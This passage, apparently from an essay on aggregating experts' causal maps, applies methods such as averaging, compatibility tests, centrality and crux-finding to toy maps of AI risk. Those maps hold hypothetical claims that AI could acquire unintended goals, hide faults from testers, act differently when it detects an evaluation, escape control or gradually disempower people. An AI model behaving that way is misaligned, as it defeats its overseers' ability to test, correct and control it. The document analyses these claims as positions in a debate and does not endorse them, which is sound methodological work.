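Judging each link separately can also hide agreement. Bradley and colleagues describe a group whose members all believe that one thing leads to another but disagree about the steps in between. Each link then has only a few supporters, so the merged map may be empty even though everyone agrees on the overall effect. The takeover and gradual-loss maps have this problem, since both lead from competition to loss of control but through different steps. Bradley and colleagues offer no specific remedy. One simple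 precaution is to work out what each person's map implies before merging, and to report how many people think that competition increases the risk alongside the links they give as reasons.

Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the map first and then averaging people's probabilities for each item given its causes. This lets the aid agency rely on climatologists for rainfall and on political scientists for conflict. But people may have to answer questions about arrows they reject. Someone who thinks famine causes conflict but crop yields don't might still expect more conflict after a bad harvest, because bad harvests often come with famine. Their answer should reflect that correlation if the question is about evidence, but not if it is about causes.

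### Merging only what fits together

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, reply that some models shouldn't be merged at all. They ask experts for equations as well as arrows, so that each model specifies what would happen if somebody intervened. Two models are compatible if they give the same account of the causes of every item they share, though one account may be more detailed. The merged model uses the more detailed account for each item.

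In one example, two experts model domestic violence. The first thinks that violence leads victims to call the police, which leads to arrests. The second draws an arrow straight from violence to arrests and includes the effect of arrests on later violence. If the experts' equations agree, the merged model takes the calls to the police from the first expert's model and the effects of arrest from the second's. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no loops and that each expert's conclusions still hold in it, given suitable default values for background factors.

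Two of the famine experts fail the test because one thinks that conflict affects famine only by reducing crop yields, while the other thinks it also affects famine directly. They cannot both be right at any level of detail. When models are incompatible like this, Alrajeh and colleagues suggest breaking them into parts, merging the parts that agree, and giving each competing version of the rest a probability based on how much the decision maker trusts the experts. This would suit the AI dispute much better than averaging, because it leaves the disagreement visible.

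Alrajeh and colleagues say their method meets every condition of the theorem except the requirement to treat yes and no alike, which they consider unreasonable. They count universal domain among the conditions it meets, but the method does not merge many pairs of models, which surely weakens that condition. They also assume that experts who use the same name for an item mean the same thing. Published threat models rarely include anything like equations.

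Strict compatibility also causes a problem when an expert leaves out an arrow only because it lies outside her specialism. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, therefore record which possible causes each expert considered. In their example, one chemist studies a reaction and another studies how one of its ingredients forms. Each knows that temperature affects the process they study. Each model lacks an arrow that the other has, so the two are incompatible by Alrajeh and colleagues' definition. If the record shows that neither chemist had considered the other's arrow, the merged model can include both.

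The rule is to prefer the expert who considered everything the other considered, provided her model can also explain the other's results. This makes it possible to distinguish a causal link that a sceptic considered and rejected from one the sceptic never considered.

The method doesn't always prevent loops. If one model has A affecting B and C affecting D, and the other has B affecting C and D affecting A, merging them creates a loop. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest checking for this before merging. They also treat each expert's model as a record of what happened under various conditions, which is a more serious problem for AI risk. Because nobody has observed an AI takeover, much of what one expert's model would have to explain is another expert's prediction.

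### A crowd that matched the scientists

The best evidence for averaging comes from a study of pike fishing. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) collected fuzzy cognitive maps from 218 members of angling clubs in north-western Germany (135 ordinary anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers). Participants mapped what affects the pike population, using the same list of concepts and blank cards for any they wanted to add. For comparison, the researchers averaged maps made by 17 fishery scientists into a reference map.

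The researchers combined the 218 maps into a crowd map by taking medians, first within each of the three groups and then across the groups. About 70% of the strong links in either the crowd map or the scientists' map appeared in both. The same overlap was between 53% and 63% for maps from a single group, and about 30% for a map averaged from random ones. The crowd map also behaved most like the scientists' map in 10,000 simulated scenarios.

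Averaging everyone in a single stage worked much less well. Beyond a certain point, adding more people made the merged map worse, whereas adding people improved the two-stage map. Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, which reprints the article, scores each method's overall match to the scientists' map, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all individuals | 0.36 |
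| Average within groups, then average across groups | 0.56 |
| Average within groups, then weighted average | 0.59 |
| Average within groups, then geometric mean | 0.62 |
| Average within groups, then median | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from weighting the three groups equally, because anglers made up 62% of the sample and dominated the unweighted average. Using the median brought a further improvement, less than half as large.

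Aminpour and colleagues attribute the harm from larger samples to social influence. Anglers learn from other anglers, so adding more of them repeats the same biases and drowns out specialist knowledge. This is plausible, but the researchers assumed the influence without measuring it. The default formula may also contribute. It keeps every link that anyone draws, even if everyone else leaves it out, so a larger sample brings in more eccentric links.

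The participants were well-informed laypeople. German anglers have to take a 30-hour course to get a licence, and 85% of the fisheries managers had also taken a course in managing fisheries. The scientists' map was an average of opinions, so the study shows that the crowd agreed with experts, not that either was right about pike. In the argument over AI, people seriously dispute which concepts belong in the map, and Aminpour and colleagues say they don't know whether their result would hold in such cases.

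### Averaging without a reference map

AI risk has no equivalent of the 17 scientists, because the experts themselves disagree. Without a reference map, nobody can tell whether a larger sample has made the merged map better or worse. Anglers have years of experience with the lakes they fish, while people who predict an AI catastrophe are reasoning about something that hasn't happened. Their errors may be strongly correlated too, since many of them have read the same few books and essays.

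Two-stage averaging requires somebody to choose the groups, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose that 60 academics rate a link at 0.2, 30 engineers rate it at 0.3 and ten safety researchers rate it at 0.9. The plain average is 0.30. Averaging the three groups' means gives 0.47. If the analyst combines the academics and engineers into one group, averaging the two groups' means gives 0.57. In the fishery, the researchers could check such choices against the scientists' map. For AI risk, choosing the groups means deciding how much each side's opinion should count.

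If an undrawn link counts as 0, taking the median of three groups removes any link that only one group draws. Applied to takeover, gradual loss and scepticism, the median would delete all eight links. Some other methods ask participants to rate each other's credibility, but in a dispute this polarised the ratings would probably reproduce the disagreement.

Researchers can still test parts of the dispute, such as whether current systems behave differently when they detect an evaluation, or whether companies under competitive pressure shorten their safety tests. They could then compare the merged links with the results to see which way of averaging is most accurate. If one method does well, that is some reason to trust it on the links nobody can test, but not a strong one, because the catastrophic steps may depend on systems unlike any that exist.

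### When a new path is a discovery

A path that nobody held can still be correct. The two chemists each knew one effect of temperature, and their merged model can predict something that neither could alone. Such new predictions are part of the reason to merge maps.

The contributors can often settle whether a new path in the merged map is real by saying whether they accept each other's links. If both experts on safety rules accept the other's link, the path is a discovery, and both have a new reason to worry about strict rules. If only one does, the analyst has found a specific disagreement. If neither does, the path is an artifact of the merging.

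Even two accepted links may not make a valid path. The first expert might mean that strict rules push a few small companies abroad, and the second that testing suffers only when the leading developers move. Both links are true, but the first effect is too small to cause the second. A path can also fail because its links work on different timescales. If companies take ten years to move, the path has little bearing on a catastrophe that someone expects in three.

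Loops call for the same questions, and it helps to check which factors each contributor's map included. The famine experts all mapped yields, famine and conflict, but each left out the link that would have closed the loop. They may well have considered that link and rejected it, so the majority's loop is suspect.

Suppose instead that an economist says AI reduces governments' need for taxes from workers. A political scientist says that governments less dependent on those taxes pay less attention to voters, and a labour lawyer says that governments which ignore voters do less to stop companies replacing workers with AI. Together, these claims form a vicious circle. None of the three had all the concepts on their own map, so the links missing from each map are weak evidence of what that person would say about them. The loop closely resembles part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual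 disempowerment, but the three specialists could have produced it even if none of them had thought of that idea.

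## Reading a merged map

A merged map can contain hundreds of concepts. As a rule of thumb, a map with more than about 40 is hard to understand on a screen, according to Banxia Software's *Decision Explorer User's Guide* (2017), the manual for the program that Eden and Ackermann use. For larger maps, analysts calculate which concepts have the most links, where chains of causes begin and end, and which parts of the map belong together.

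The same result can mean different things on different maps. Eden, Ackermann and Cropper (1992), in *The Analysis of Cause Maps*, note that mappers follow many different coding conventions, so there is arguably no general way to analyse a cause map. An analyst can interpret a result only in light of the map's purpose and the theory behind it. The paper presents its measures as a set of indicators of the map's complexity, and leaves open how that relates to the complexity of someone's thinking. Colin Eden's *Analyzing cognitive maps to help structure issues or problems* (2004) considers how the analyses can help a consultant working with a client on a messy problem.

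The merged map of takeover, gradual loss and scepticism has only seven concepts and eight links, so readers can check each analysis by hand.

### Central concepts

The simplest way to analyze a merged map is to count the links at each concept. If a concept has many links, people have described its causes and effects in detail, so it may be a key issue.

A refinement also counts indirect links, but with less weight. Each concept one link away adds 1 to the score, each concept two links away adds 1/2, and each concept three links away adds 1/3. In Banxia Software's example, a concept has four others at one link, five at two, four at three and two at four, so its score is 4 + 2.5 + 1.32 + 0.5 = 8.32. The program normally stops at three links. The table below also stops at three and ignores the direction of the arrows.

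| Concept | Links in | Links out | Total | Distance-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.33 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.33 |
| Competition | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.83 |
| Unintended goals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.83 |
| Faults fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.83 |
| Dependence on people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.83 |
| Roles handed to AI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.67 |

Early release and loss of control tie for first on both measures. On larger maps, the top concept often depends on the measure. Murphy and Jones (2018), in *Give me the place to stand*, analysed a map of 30 concepts and 49 links about reforming the school curriculum in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. "Innovation education" had the most links (eight), but "innovation capacity" had the most outgoing ones (four). "Lack of emphasis on innovation skills and competencies" ranked first on a measure of how few steps separate a concept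 from all the others. Murphy and Jones note that researchers have not settled on a best measure, so anyone using these measures has to decide what kind of importance matters.

### Starting points, outcomes and options

Users of Decision Explorer call a concept with no outgoing links a head and one with no incoming links a tail. In Eden and Ackermann's maps, heads are normally outcomes that people want and tails are actions they could take, because the interviewer builds each map upwards from actions to goals. The merged AI map has one head, loss of control, and one tail, competition. Reading it in the usual way would mistake a disaster for a goal and competition for an action, which is why Eden and colleagues insist on considering how a map was coded.

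Heads and tails also help readers find gaps in a map. Murphy and Jones found five tails on their map, including the low price of oil and generational shifts in work. These have causes, but the mappers had left them outside the map's scope. Similarly, competition is a tail on the merged map only because none of the three small maps includes a cause of it, so its position doesn't show that it is the root cause of AI risk.

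An analyst can also look for "potent" options, meaning concepts that lead to many outcomes. This is useless while the map has only one outcome, since all six other concepts lead to it. But suppose the analyst divides loss of control into a sudden seizure of power and a gradual loss of influence. Unintended goals and the fixing of faults affect the first, while the second follows from institutions' lower dependence on people. Competition now leads to both outcomes and every other concept leads to only one, so a measure to reduce competition would be the most potent option.

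Potency doesn't depend on the signs of the links, though, so an option that reaches every outcome on the map might make some of them worse. Competition, for example, raises the chance of a sudden seizure by one path and lowers it by another.

### Paths, loops and clusters

Of the three paths from competition to loss of control, two are positive and one, which runs through the fixing of faults, is negative. The map doesn't show how strong each path is, so readers can't work out the overall effect by counting paths.

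The paths show that the disagreement begins at early release, which has opposite effects on loss of control in the takeover and sceptical maps. Its effect is therefore a candidate crux. The path through unintended goals and the path through the fixing of faults both include the arrow from competition to early release, so that arrow can't explain why the two paths differ in sign.

A government minister who saw only a summary of the map might never learn that the experts disagree. Decision Explorer can collapse a map by hiding all but a few chosen concepts and drawing an arrow wherever a path connects two of them. If an analyst kept only competition, early release and loss of control, a single arrow would replace the two opposing paths from early release. According to the manual, the program may be unable to assign the right sign to such an arrow.

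Loop analysis lists a map's feedback loops. A loop reinforces a change if the signs of its links multiply to a plus, and counteracts it if they multiply to a minus. The merged map has no loops, which is a serious omission because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on them. Suppose institutions that depend less on people also do less to stop companies from replacing people. This would add a negative link from dependence on people back to roles handed to AI, which would form a reinforcing loop with the existing negative link in the other direction. Jedlička's point about public opposition would add a counteracting loop.

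A loop can also result from a wrongly drawn link. Such links are common in maps of more than 100 concepts, and the manual recommends loop analysis partly to find them.

Cluster analysis divides a large map into topics. Banxia Software's *Decision Explorer Newsletter Compendium* (2010) explains that the program gives each pair of concepts a score:

number of concepts linked to both ÷ number of concepts linked to either.

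The clustering method puts pairs with high scores in the same cluster, then combines small clusters into larger ones, without using the wording of the concepts. On the merged map, "unintended goals" and "faults fixed" are each linked only to "early release" and "loss of control", so they score 2 ÷ 2 = 1, the maximum, even though the first is the main danger for the person who fears a takeover and the second is the sceptic's main protection. "Roles handed to AI" and "dependence on people" are consecutive steps in one person's story, but they score 0 because no third concept is linked to both.

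A high score can therefore mean that two concepts are rival answers to the same question, in this case what early release leads to. Most people wouldn't expect a cluster to mean that. Banxia Software advises treating the clusters as a hypothesis about the map's structure.

### How easily the ranking changes

Link counts depend on how finely the mapper divides each concept. Suppose the mapper replaces competition between developers with three concepts: competition for customers, for investment and for military contracts. Each leads to early release and to roles handed to AI, as the original concept did. Nobody has changed their mind, but early release now has five links and roles handed to AI has four, so roles handed to AI moves ahead of loss of control.

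A talkative contributor has a similar effect. In a longer interview, the person who fears a gradual loss might give three more reasons why institutions will need people less: taxes on AI companies will replace taxes on wages, robots will replace soldiers, and software will do most police work. Dependence on people then has five links and becomes the most central concept.

| Concept | Original links | Competition split in three | Longer interview |
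|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Roles handed to AI | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dependence on people | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Real maps are vulnerable to this because their concepts vary so much in scope. According to Banxia Software, some concepts on a typical map cover small details and others cover entire policy areas.

Counting the people who mention a concept is more robust than counting its links. By that measure, loss of control ranks first, and dependence on people has a count of one, no matter how much the person who raised it says about it. Analysts can also redo the ranking with a few other reasonable ways of dividing the concepts. If the top concept keeps changing, they should not base advice on the ranking.

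### Measuring the distance between two maps

Other measures compare whole maps. Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed calculating how far apart two people's maps are, partly to put qualitative comparisons on a more objective basis. Two maps can differ in their concepts, in their links, or in the strength of links they share. Markóczy and Goldberg later refined the calculation, which in outline is

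distance = total difference between the maps ÷ largest difference possible.

The result is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that differ as much as they can.

Ignoring link strengths, the distance between the takeover and sceptical maps is their actual difference divided by the largest possible difference. The takeover map has four concepts and the sceptical map has three, and both include early release and loss of control. These two shared concepts form two ordered pairs, each of which could differ by up to 2, since one person might draw a positive link and the other a negative one. The takeover map has ten other ordered pairs and the sceptical map has four, and each of these could differ by up to 1. The largest possible difference is therefore 2 × 2 + 10 + 4 = 18. The two maps contain five links in total and share none, so the actual difference is 5 and the distance is 5 ÷ 18 = 0.28.

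That is surprisingly low for two maps that share no links. It is low because pairs that nobody linked count as agreement, as they do in the plain percentage of agreement between coders. The formula also has a stricter setting, which counts a difference for every pair that includes a concept that appears on only one map, even if nobody linked the pair.

| Maps compared | Counting only the links drawn | Stricter setting |
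|---|---|---|
| Takeover and gradual loss | 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 | 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83 |
| Takeover and sceptical | 5 ÷ 18 = 0.28 | 14 ÷ 18 = 0.78 |

The choice of setting determines whether the takeover map is closer to the other pessimist's map or to the sceptic's. With maps this small, the margins are slight, but a report that gave only one column could mislead readers about who agrees with whom.

Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, found a similar problem with two textbook diagrams of a growing company. The distance formula gave 22 ÷ 203, or about 0.11, which suggests the diagrams are very similar. But they shared only three links, 27% of the links in one diagram and 18% of those in the other. Neither measure accounts for feedback loops, which the diagrams were designed to show.

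### Factions and boundaries in real groups

Comparing maps can reveal subgroups that a team didn't know it had. In *Cognitive Factions in a Top Management Team*, Tegarden, Tegarden and Sheetz (2009) describe a way to find "cognitive factions", groups of managers who share beliefs that differ from their colleagues'. The managers first define and agree on a list of strategic factors, and then each makes a separate map. This order prevents differences in vocabulary from looking like differences in belief.

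Tegarden and colleagues then examine the causal paths on each faction's maps and sort the concepts into givens, means and ends. Roughly, a given has mostly outgoing links, an end has mostly incoming ones, and a means has both. Two factions might agree on every factor and still disagree about its role. For example, one group of AI researchers might treat competition as a given that policy has to work around, while another treats it as something governments can reduce. Agreeing on a fixed list of factors first, however, leaves some worries out.

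Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring*, let each group choose its own concepts. They worked in Thamesmead, a housing area in south-east London with many parks, lakes and canals, now undergoing a 30-year regeneration. Local organisations first agreed that their shared concern was how to improve the buildings, green space and water so that people would look after them in the long term. Two groups of four people then mapped this concern separately. Members of one group came from local government, a water company, an environmental charity and the Environment Agency. Members of the other were staff from the housing association that manages much of the area.

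| | Environment and government group | Housing association group |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 246 | 220 |
| Most linked concept | Recreational use of the natural environment | Investment programme |
| Second most linked | Biodiversity | Biodiversity |
| Largest themes (number of concepts) | Socio-economic (23), natural capital (17) | Socio-economic (25), governance (23) |

Three researchers sorted the concepts into themes by meaning, first separately and then together until they agreed, instead of relying on the kind of cluster analysis the software does. The themes revealed large gaps in both groups' maps. The housing association's map had 23 concepts about governance but only one about managing water. The environment and government group's map had 14 concepts about managing water but only one about governance, which was funding.

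The environment and government group also drew a loop that the housing association missed. The group believed that when more people use the natural areas, biodiversity falls, which makes the areas less attractive and so reduces their use. A plan to get more residents outdoors could therefore lose part of its effect, and no one could tell this from the housing association's map.

At a final workshop, the groups discussed the comparison and chose residents' use of green space and water as the focus for further modelling. This concept had only medium centrality on the housing association's map, so the groups would not have chosen it by counting its links. They raised reasons that the maps didn't contain, including how people had used outdoor space during the pandemic.

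The study compares two groups of four, so one colleague's absence could explain some of the gaps. The gaps are also differences in attention, not necessarily disagreements. Housing staff who leave out flooding may well think it is important but somebody else's job. The takeover and gradual-loss maps may differ in a similar way, since neither contradicts the other.

### From central concepts to cruxes

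A central concept is not necessarily a crux, because centrality ranks concepts and a crux on a map is usually a link. Loss of control has as many links as early release, but asking people whether it matters would not settle the disagreement, since all three treat it as the outcome to avoid.

*Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps* (Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2012) makes a similar criticism of distance measures. Two people with very different maps can reach the same overall conclusion, while people with nearly identical maps can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about one link that many paths run through.

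Their alternative is to work out which links matter most to people's conclusions. They tested it on 94 employees affected by the merger of two Dutch inspection agencies. Every employee rated the same 22 links from −3 to 3. The strength of a path is the product of its ratings, scaled so that long paths can be as strong as short ones:

path strength = (product of the ratings) ÷ 3^(number of links − 1).

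One employee thought the merger would reduce responsibility at work (−2), that responsibility improved collaboration (2), and that collaboration improved productivity (2). This path has a strength of −8 ÷ 9, or −0.89. Averaging all ten possible indirect paths from the merger to productivity gave −0.56, and the employee's direct estimate was −1. Septer and colleagues then averaged the effects on four goals to get an overall score for each person. The scores correlated strongly with employees' support for the merger, which is encouraging, but people who already disliked the merger may have rated the links to match that opinion.

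The last step is to find the links on which agreement would most reduce the differences in people's attitudes. The same calculation works on the merged AI map once people have rated its links. Suppose the person who fears a takeover and the sceptic give these ratings:

| Link | Fears takeover | Sceptic | Gap if they agreed on this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition → early release | 3 | 3 | 1.33 |
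| Early release → unintended goals | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unintended goals → loss of control | 3 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Early release → faults fixed | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Faults fixed → loss of control | −3 | −3 | 1.33 |
| Competition → roles handed to AI | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Roles handed to AI → dependence on people | −3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Dependence on people → loss of control | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

For the person who fears a takeover, the three paths from competition to loss of control have strengths of 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.67. The sceptic's are 1, −3 and 0, which average −0.67. The two averages differ by 1.33.

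Their two largest disagreements, each 3 points, are about whether early release gets faults fixed and whether handing roles to AI makes institutions less dependent on people. The first is the best candidate for a crux, because agreeing on it would close three-quarters of the gap. Agreeing on the second wouldn't narrow the gap, because both people think that how much institutions depend on people has no effect on control.

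Strengths are enough for ranking policies, but when people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, the map needs probabilities. If catastrophe requires every step in a chain, then settling a disagreement about one step changes the total by

(difference on that step) × (product of the other steps' probabilities).

For the two researchers at 59% and 7%, who disagreed about only one of five steps, this comes to 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 52 percentage points, which is the whole gap. If they both gave one of the other four steps a 1% chance, the same disagreement would account for only about 0.6 percentage points.

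Someone who fears more than one route to disaster will change their estimate of the total risk less than a reader would expect from a single chain on the map. If a person gives a takeover and a gradual loss of control a 20% chance each and treats them as independent, their total risk is 36%. If a discussion convinced them that a takeover was impossible, the total would still be 20%.

These calculations assume that people's conclusions follow from their maps, but sometimes they don't. The person who fears a takeover might concede that early release gets faults fixed and remain just as worried, for a reason that never came up in the interview. So the mapper has to ask what each person would conclude if they were wrong about the disputed link. If the answer doesn't match the calculation, the map is probably missing something the person believes.

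## How the facilitator shapes the map

The way a facilitator runs the session and words the contributions can change what the group concludes, even if the facilitator adds no beliefs to the map. The facilitator makes dozens of decisions about the map, most of which look routine, before anyone counts links or looks for cruxes.

### Where the facilitator decides something

The facilitator's first decision is whom to invite. *Group model-building*, by Vennix, Scheper and Willems, describes a Dutch government department responsible for the North Sea, the country's harbours and its commercial fleet. Shipowners were moving to foreign flags for lower taxes and looser rules, and some staff thought the subsidies to the Dutch fleet were a waste of money. Nine people mapped the problem in three sessions of three hours. They quickly agreed that the department needed all three responsibilities, because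 losing the fleet would reduce its influence over the other two and eventually endanger the department itself. They may have been right, but if someone from the finance ministry had been in the room, the group might not have taken the department's survival for granted as a goal.

The facilitator also chooses the words when turning two minutes of a participant's talk into a phrase on a screen. Franco and Nielsen (2018), in *Examining Group Facilitation In Situ*, studied video recordings of four workshops to see how facilitators use "formulations", or restatements of what someone has just said. Some formulations encourage the group to reflect, and others move it towards action.

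Suppose the sceptic from the three small maps says that releasing systems early teaches engineers a lot, as long as each step is small. The facilitator asks, "So early release gets faults fixed?" The sceptic doesn't want to quibble and says yes. The condition about small steps is lost, and the person who fears a takeover will attack a claim the sceptic never quite made. A better question would have been, "Does that hold for any early release, or only for small ones?", because it invites a correction.

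The facilitator's choice of which concepts to combine can matter even more. For example, splitting "early release" into two concepts removes one of the merged map's three paths from competition to loss of control.

The facilitator also decides which part of a large map is on the screen when people vote on priorities. If the screen shows the part about takeover, handing human roles to AI may get few votes only because nobody can see it.

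Finally, the facilitator shapes the map by choosing when to end the discussion. If it ends just after the sceptic has explained how engineers learn from early releases, the map will show only the benefit of those releases. With ten more minutes, the person who fears a takeover might have added that capable systems can hide their faults from testers.

### Two opening questions

The opening question probably has the largest effect, because it determines which beliefs people think are relevant. Suppose one facilitator asks the holders of the three small maps, "How could AI escape control?" and another asks them, "What will decide how AI affects society?" They might answer as follows.

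| Contributor | "How could AI escape control?" | "What will decide how AI affects society?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fears a takeover | Competition leads to early release, then to unintended goals, then to escape | The same chain, as one influence among several |
| Fears a gradual loss | Nothing, because this scenario needs no escape | Competition leads to human roles being handed to AI, which lowers wages and institutions' dependence on people |
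| Sceptic | Early release gets faults fixed, which prevents escape | Fast-changing organisations hand more roles to AI, which makes services cheaper |
| Most linked concept | Early release (3 links) | Human roles handed to AI (5 links) |

A reader who saw only the first map would conclude that the timing of releases is the central issue, and would not learn that a gradual loss of control was a possibility. The second map includes that possibility but omits the dispute over whether early release gets faults fixed, which was the best candidate for a crux between the sceptic and the person who fears a takeover. The sceptic didn't talk about escape because nobody asked about it.

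Both questions are reasonable, and a facilitator could ask either without trying to influence the answer. Even a time limit can exclude a position. An interviewer who asks what could go wrong in the next ten years will hear little about a loss of influence that takes forty years.

A facilitator could ask both questions, or have each camp write one and ask everyone all of them. This takes longer, but it shows which parts of a person's map depend on the question.

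### Groups with and without a facilitator

Most of the evidence on facilitators concerns how well groups work, which is easier to measure than their effect on the map. Shields's *The Role of Group Dynamics in Mental Model Development* reports one of the few experiments. In June 1999, 58 employees of a large American airline worked in 14 small groups on a plan to introduce a change in a fictional organisation. They had 50 minutes and could adjust six policy levers. Some groups read a written case, and others used a computer simulation of the organisation.

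With each method, some groups organised themselves and others had a facilitator. The facilitators were volunteers from a local professional association. They followed a script of questions about what the key relationships in the system were, why these were important, and what would happen if the group carried out its plan.

Participants answered questions about the organisation before and after the session. Those in facilitated groups scored significantly better on two of the three measures. This comparison seems to pool the scores from before and after, so part of the difference may have existed at the start. The effect varied with the method and the measure. On one rating task, people who had used the simulation did worse with a facilitator than without one. Shields suggests that groups without a facilitator had more time for trial and error because nobody was asking them to explain themselves.

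Two raters then listened to recordings of the groups and counted four kinds of comment: proposals, reasons for proposals, remarks on how to organise the work, and attempts to draw others out. Having a facilitator significantly increased only the last kind, which is close to what the script required. Facilitation made no significant difference to whether members agreed with the final plan or felt that it reflected their views.

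The choice of method had clearer effects. Groups that used the written case gave more reasons, while groups that used the simulation made more proposals. Members of the simulation groups also felt they had more input into the plan (an average of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.48). The person who chose the materials may therefore have influenced the discussion more than the person who chaired it.

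The experiment is too weak to support firm conclusions. With 14 groups, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Employees attended one of four sessions, and each session seems to have used one combination of method and facilitation, so the groups may have differed in ways besides method and facilitation. The paper is also an unfinished draft, and its discussion contradicts its tables about which groups tried most often to draw people out.

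Participants in group model building, in which a group builds a causal diagram or simulation with a facilitator, tend to value the facilitator highly. Vennix and colleagues asked 26 participants in four Dutch projects to rate how much various elements contributed to success, from −5 (obstructed the sessions) to 5 (contributed very much).

| Element | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside facilitator | 3.80 |
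| Causal diagrams | 3.46 |
| Open discussion | 3.42 |
| Displaying the diagrams | 3.28 |
| Workbooks | 2.65 |

Participants who gave the facilitator more credit also reported more commitment to the conclusions. This could be because good facilitators create commitment, or because people who like the conclusions feel warmly towards whoever facilitated.

Akkermans and Vennix (1997), in *Clients' opinions on group model-building*, studied six commercial projects, on subjects from newspaper distribution to bank branches. They interviewed about 80% of the participants and compared the projects on dozens of qualities. Where clients thought the facilitation was skilful, they also described the work as focused and the communication as good. Good communication was associated with consensus and a sense of owning the model. People who felt they owned the model were more committed to acting on it.

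Attendance alone did not produce this sense of ownership. In the one project that clearly failed, the chief executive had forced everyone to attend. The subject was politically sensitive, communication was poor, and hardly anyone felt that the model was theirs. In two other projects, people missed sessions, yet ownership was fairly high. Across the six projects, people were less willing to cooperate when the problem was more politically sensitive. A mapping exercise on AI risk might also go badly if it relied on funders or employers to make prominent opponents attend.

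Akkermans was the consultant on all six projects and also led the research. He and Vennix took precautions, such as having an assistant cross-check the coding and asking clients to review the analysis. But because he led every project, differences in how clients rated the facilitation can't be mainly due to differences between facilitators. An easy problem and a friendly client may have made him look more skilful on some projects.

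Neither study compares maps made by the same people under different facilitators. A group can be focused, committed and pleased with its work even if the facilitator has steered it.

In *Expert and novice facilitated modelling*, Tavella and Papadopoulos (2014) compared one expert and two novice facilitators in a single workshop. The three helped a local food network apply the Viable System Model, a general scheme of what an organisation needs to survive. Much of the novices' behaviour followed the same patterns as the expert's, contrary to earlier claims that experts and novices work differently. Tavella and Papadopoulos infer that participants can learn to facilitate their own workshops. They also found differences, which led them to distinguish facilitators who belong to the group from those who come from outside. With three facilitators and one workshop, it is hard to separate the effects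 of experience from those of personality. It is also unclear how far the result applies to causal mapping, where a facilitator has no ready-made scheme to fill in.

*Making OR practice visible* (Franco and Greiffenhagen, 2018) follows an episode from a causal mapping workshop with a top management team moment by moment, to show how the people in the room get the work done and with what effects. This kind of analysis can catch a facilitator dropping a condition from someone's argument, which a questionnaire at the end of the day would miss. It can't show how often that happens, or how different the final map would have been had the condition been kept.

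### Early choices that are hard to undo

A project can drift towards one conclusion even when everyone acts in good faith. In *Path dependence in Operational Research*, Hämäläinen and Lahtinen (2016) use "path" for the sequence of steps that a modelling team actually takes, from choosing its members to collecting data. Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the path. In *Lectio Praecursoria*, a public lecture at his doctoral examination, Lahtinen (2018) says that in several cases different teams have reached different results on the same problem.

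Suppose a mapping project on AI begins with a workshop on how AI could escape control. The second workshop adds to the same map because starting again would be wasteful. A participant who fears a gradual loss of influence links her beliefs about taxes and voters to the closest existing concept, "AI escapes control". By the third workshop, a dozen links lead to that concept, and somebody points out that it now covers two different disasters. To split it, the organisers would have to ask everyone who drew one of those links which disaster they meant, so they keep the single concept and add a footnote.

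In *Path Dependence in Operational Research*, a conference talk based on the article, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) list several reasons why teams get stuck like this. People anchor on their first ideas, look for evidence that supports them, and hesitate to abandon work they have already invested in. A close-knit team may endorse its model without seriously considering another. Lahtinen also mentions tight budgets, hidden motives and an atmosphere in which people keep critical opinions to themselves.

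The order of questions can also affect the numbers on a map. The conference talk gives an example about judging importance. Suppose someone really considers three factors, A, B and C, equally important, but the method of comparison makes the first factor in each pair seem twice as important as the second. The facilitator asks her to compare A with B, and then B with C. Both answers come out as 2, so the three weights are

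A : B : C = 4 : 2 : 1.

If the facilitator had started at the other end, comparing C with B and then B with A, the result would have been 1 : 2 : 4. Which factor ranks as most important depends entirely on where the facilitator started.

When the first sequence also includes a comparison of C with A, she again answers 2. The three ratios then multiply to 8, while consistent answers would multiply to 1, which reveals the problem. The weights that best fit all three answers are equal because the biases cancel out. A mapper could use the same method when asking experts to compare the strength of three links, but Lahtinen and Hämäläinen point out that it works only if the mechanism behind the bias is well understood.

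Hiring a more experienced facilitator may not help. Lahtinen, Guillaume and Hämäläinen told a reader of their paper *The path perspective on modelling projects* that experience is probably an advantage most of the time. But an experienced modeller may be attached to one approach, and colleagues may defer to the modeller's authority when they should object.

### Servants of the process or persuaders

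Many facilitators regard neutrality as a basic rule of their profession. They believe the group should supply the content while the facilitator manages the process, making sure that everyone is heard and nobody dominates. Neutrality makes practical sense because people rarely feel that a map is theirs if they think somebody led them to it, and opponents in a bitter dispute won't come to a session run by the other side's advocate.

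The opposing view is that modelling always involves persuasion. Somebody has to choose the opening question, and every restatement leaves out part of what a speaker said. The finished diagram then gives those choices an authority that a conversation doesn't have. Kapsali, Bayer and colleagues (2021), in *The agency role of simulation models in model-building groups*, describe how building a model turns individual stories into a shared one that looks precise and legitimate. They warn that this can impose order on accounts that don't fit together.

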